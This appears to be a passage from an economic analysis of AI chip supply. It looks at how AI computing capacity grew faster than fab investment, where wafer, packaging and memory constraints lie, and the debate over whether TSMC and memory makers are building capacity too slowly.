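The 2.5-fold rate depends on the starting date. In 2023, sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold, as buyers rushed to acquire Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which included this surge, was 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI also found that the total computing power of Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The present pace is therefore close to the longer trend, and 2023 was the exception. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect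 a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The year 2025 shows how far revenue and wafers can diverge. Deloitte estimated late that year that chip revenue would grow 22%, while shipments of silicon wafers would grow 5.4%. Revenue per wafer therefore rose by

1.22 ÷ 1.054 − 1 ≈ 16%

The Semiconductor Industry Association's later revenue total would raise this to about 19%, if the wafer estimate was right.

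Higher prices for the same chips explain part of the 16%. The rest comes from a shift towards chips that sell for more per wafer and may also compute more. Deloitte expected AI chips to bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026 from about 20 million units. Chipmakers sold about 1.05 trillion chips of all kinds in 2025, so AI chips would be about 0.002% of the total (Deloitte gives 0.2%, which appears to be an arithmetic error). Because so few chips bring in so much revenue, total revenue can rise quickly while the number of wafers hardly changes.

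### How AI capacity outran factory investment

The 2.5-fold growth in AI capacity combines growth in spending with growth in price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending on AI chips grew about 68% a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capex by about 70% a year. Chipmakers' capex grew much more slowly, by only 7% in 2025.

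Fabs produced more AI chips partly by giving AI a larger share of advanced wafers. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. The two estimates cover somewhat different wafers, but that difference is too small to explain the whole increase.

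It is less clear how much the share rose between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a combined figure of about 11% for the two years. Total component costs rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, according to Epoch AI, while logic dies (the chips that do the computing) stayed at roughly 13–14% of the total, so spending on them more than doubled. The supply of advanced wafers grew much more slowly, so unless prices rose steeply, the share of wafers must have grown considerably within those two years.

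Computing capacity also grew because each chip became more powerful. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024. A year later it sold about 541,000 of the newer B300, with the combined computing power of 1.37 million H100s. This was about a third fewer chips but 73% more computing power.

Part of that gain came from using more silicon. A B300 contains two large logic dies and an H100 only one, so computation per die rose by about a quarter, while computation per chip rose 2.5-fold. A forecaster who multiplied wafer growth by the improvement per chip would count some of the extra wafers twice. Computing power also grew faster than unit shipments for Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies. Shipments rose about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while the total computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch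 AI's *Data Insights*.

Fab utilization was 69% in 2023, so many existing fabs could also increase output without new buildings. Advanced logic fabs remained busier, but AI chip designers could outbid phone and PC makers for their wafers. Memory makers shifted production towards high-bandwidth memory, which contributed to the shortage and higher price of ordinary memory.

New investment mattered most in advanced packaging. TSMC's packaging capacity rose nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to figures used by Epoch AI. 中财网 reports that advanced packaging accounts for only 10–20% of TSMC's 2026 capex budget, compared with 70–80% for advanced manufacturing processes. A relatively small investment could therefore remove a limit on AI chip output while total capex grew slowly.

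### Which gains can run out

The four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the supply of both packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. AI chip designers therefore have almost no share left to gain, and further growth in either has to come from new capacity or better products. Packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory then took its place. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

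Advanced wafers leave more room, but less than the 12% suggests. To keep AI capacity growing 2.5-fold a year while advanced wafer capacity grows 14%, AI's share of wafers and the computation from each wafer must together grow by a factor of about 2.2. If computation per area of silicon grows 1.35 times a year, as Dean assumed, the share has to grow by a factor of

2.5 ÷ (1.14 × 1.35) ≈ 1.62

a year. Starting from 12% in 2025, it would pass 50% in 2028 and reach about 84% in 2029. By 2030 it would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible. Once the share stopped rising, growth in AI capacity would fall to about 1.54-fold a year.

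The shift would probably slow well before 2029, because other buyers also need advanced chips and would pay more to keep some supply. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years, as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to a 3-nanometre process. Faster fab construction could delay the limit. SEMI made its 14% projection in June 2025, before chipmakers raised their 2026 budgets, but most of the fabs funded by those increases will not produce much before 2028.

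Bringing idle capacity into use is a one-time gain, whereas computation per chip can keep improving for longer, though unevenly. Price-performance hardly changed through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster measuring over one or two years could therefore find almost no progress or very rapid progress, depending on the years chosen.

Even with buyers competing for advanced wafers, SEMI's projected growth of 14% is well below the 25% a year (22% as a continuous rate) that Davidson expected in an all-out expansion. Recent growth in AI capacity does not confirm his estimate, because much of that growth came from sources other than new fabs.

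### Do fabs now limit growth?

In January 2026, Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argued that TSMC's caution was holding back AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all reported more demand than they could supply. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said cloud companies had told him that chips were the bottleneck and that they had planned their power supplies years before. TSMC raised its capex sharply in 2021 but then held it almost flat, with declines in 2023 and 2024, as the cloud companies began their AI expansion. Because fabs take so long to build, those decisions limited supply in 2026.

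TSMC's capex rose 37% in 2025, to $41 billion, and its original plan for 2026 implied a rise of about 32%. Stratechery argued that this was too little because cloud companies were increasing their own spending faster and the new fabs would mainly serve demand in 2028 and later. TSMC has since raised the plan to $60–64 billion, about 50% more than in 2025. That weakens the claim that TSMC was braking "harder than ever", but the increase is still smaller than the cloud companies' 70% increase.

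The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean made nearly the opposite argument in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025). They describe a "fab capex overhang", meaning that fabs cost very little compared with what buyers already pay for AI chips. TSMC had invested about $150 billion over five years. If that investment loses its value over five years and Nvidia uses a fifth of TSMC's capacity, Nvidia's share comes to

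$150 billion ÷ 5 × 20% = $6 billion a year

Nvidia was making about $200 billion in revenue from this. Its 2025 earnings could have paid for three years of TSMC's capex, so Patel and Dean thought it could afford to subsidise new fabs.

The $6 billion excludes the memory makers' fabs, although memory accounted for 63% of AI chips' component costs by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But all the components for the four largest designers' AI chips cost only $52 billion that year, about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. Patel and Dean are therefore still right on their main point that buyers could pay much more for new capacity without making AI chips unaffordable.

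However, money cannot shorten construction by much. A fab that Nvidia paid for in 2026 would still add little output before 2028. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that we cannot infer from the low cost of fabs whether TSMC's existing 3-nanometre fabs can meet demand for Rubin. Stratechery's account is therefore more convincing for the next two or three years, and Patel and Dean's for later years, if someone accepts the financial risk soon.

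Stratechery's argument is less convincing for the immediate past. When AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers, their designers could outbid other customers for them, and packaging and memory limited supply more than wafers did. More spending on logic fabs in 2023 would probably have done little for AI chip supply in 2025. But TSMC also controlled most of the packaging, so its decisions still affected that supply.

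### Why chipmakers held back

Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from its capex. If demand disappears, the company still has to depreciate its fabs, and excess capacity lowers its prices for years. Stratechery accepts that TSMC's caution is rational but argues that the company is passing risk to the cloud companies, which lose revenue when they cannot get enough chips. In its view, only serious competition from Samsung or Intel would persuade TSMC to build much faster. That pressure looked weak in April 2026, when van Gerven reported that capex was expected to stay flat or fall at Intel and most other foundries.

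The danger may be smaller than Wei feared. According to Deloitte, AI chips use so little of the world's manufacturing capacity that a fall in AI demand would probably not leave fabs idle. This is more reassuring about the fabs that existed in 2025 than about new ones that TSMC builds mainly for AI customers.

Memory makers have suffered more from overbuilding. Van Gerven (2025), in *The semiconductor industry is showing restraint amid AI boom*, attributed chipmakers' modest increases in capex to earlier boom-and-bust cycles. Investors also remember those cycles, and they reacted coolly in spring 2026 when Micron added $5 billion to its budget and SK Hynix committed more than $8 billion to EUV lithography equipment, according to Global Semi Research's *Memory Chipmakers Aren't Spending Too Much—They're Spending Too Little* (2026). Global Semi Research thought the fear of another glut was mistaken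 because AI had changed demand permanently. That may be true, but chipmakers have to pay for new fabs before they know whether the demand will last.

Scarcity has also been profitable. If Gartner is right, memory makers will almost quadruple their revenue in 2026 with only a small increase in wafer capacity. Such a company can easily afford to expand, but has less reason to hurry unless it expects a rival to expand first.

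Buyers have begun to take on some of the risk. Epoch AI says large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and EUV machines at SK Hynix. Morningstar analyst Phelix Lee found that new long-term supply agreements appeared to place larger financial obligations on customers, and expected this to support further increases in memory capex in 2026 and 2027 (SMM's *Morningstar* (2026)). These arrangements resemble what Patel and Dean proposed.

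In its October 2026 outlook, as reported by 박, SEMI expects construction to begin on 20 fabs or production lines in 2026 and 18 in 2027. It expects 13 new ones to start operating or produce their first wafers in 2026, and 23 in 2027. It forecasts that spending on equipment for 300-millimetre fabs will reach $227 billion by 2029, which implies growth of about 15% a year from 2026. That is several times the historical growth rates for capex, but less than a quarter of the rate at which cloud companies have been increasing their spending.
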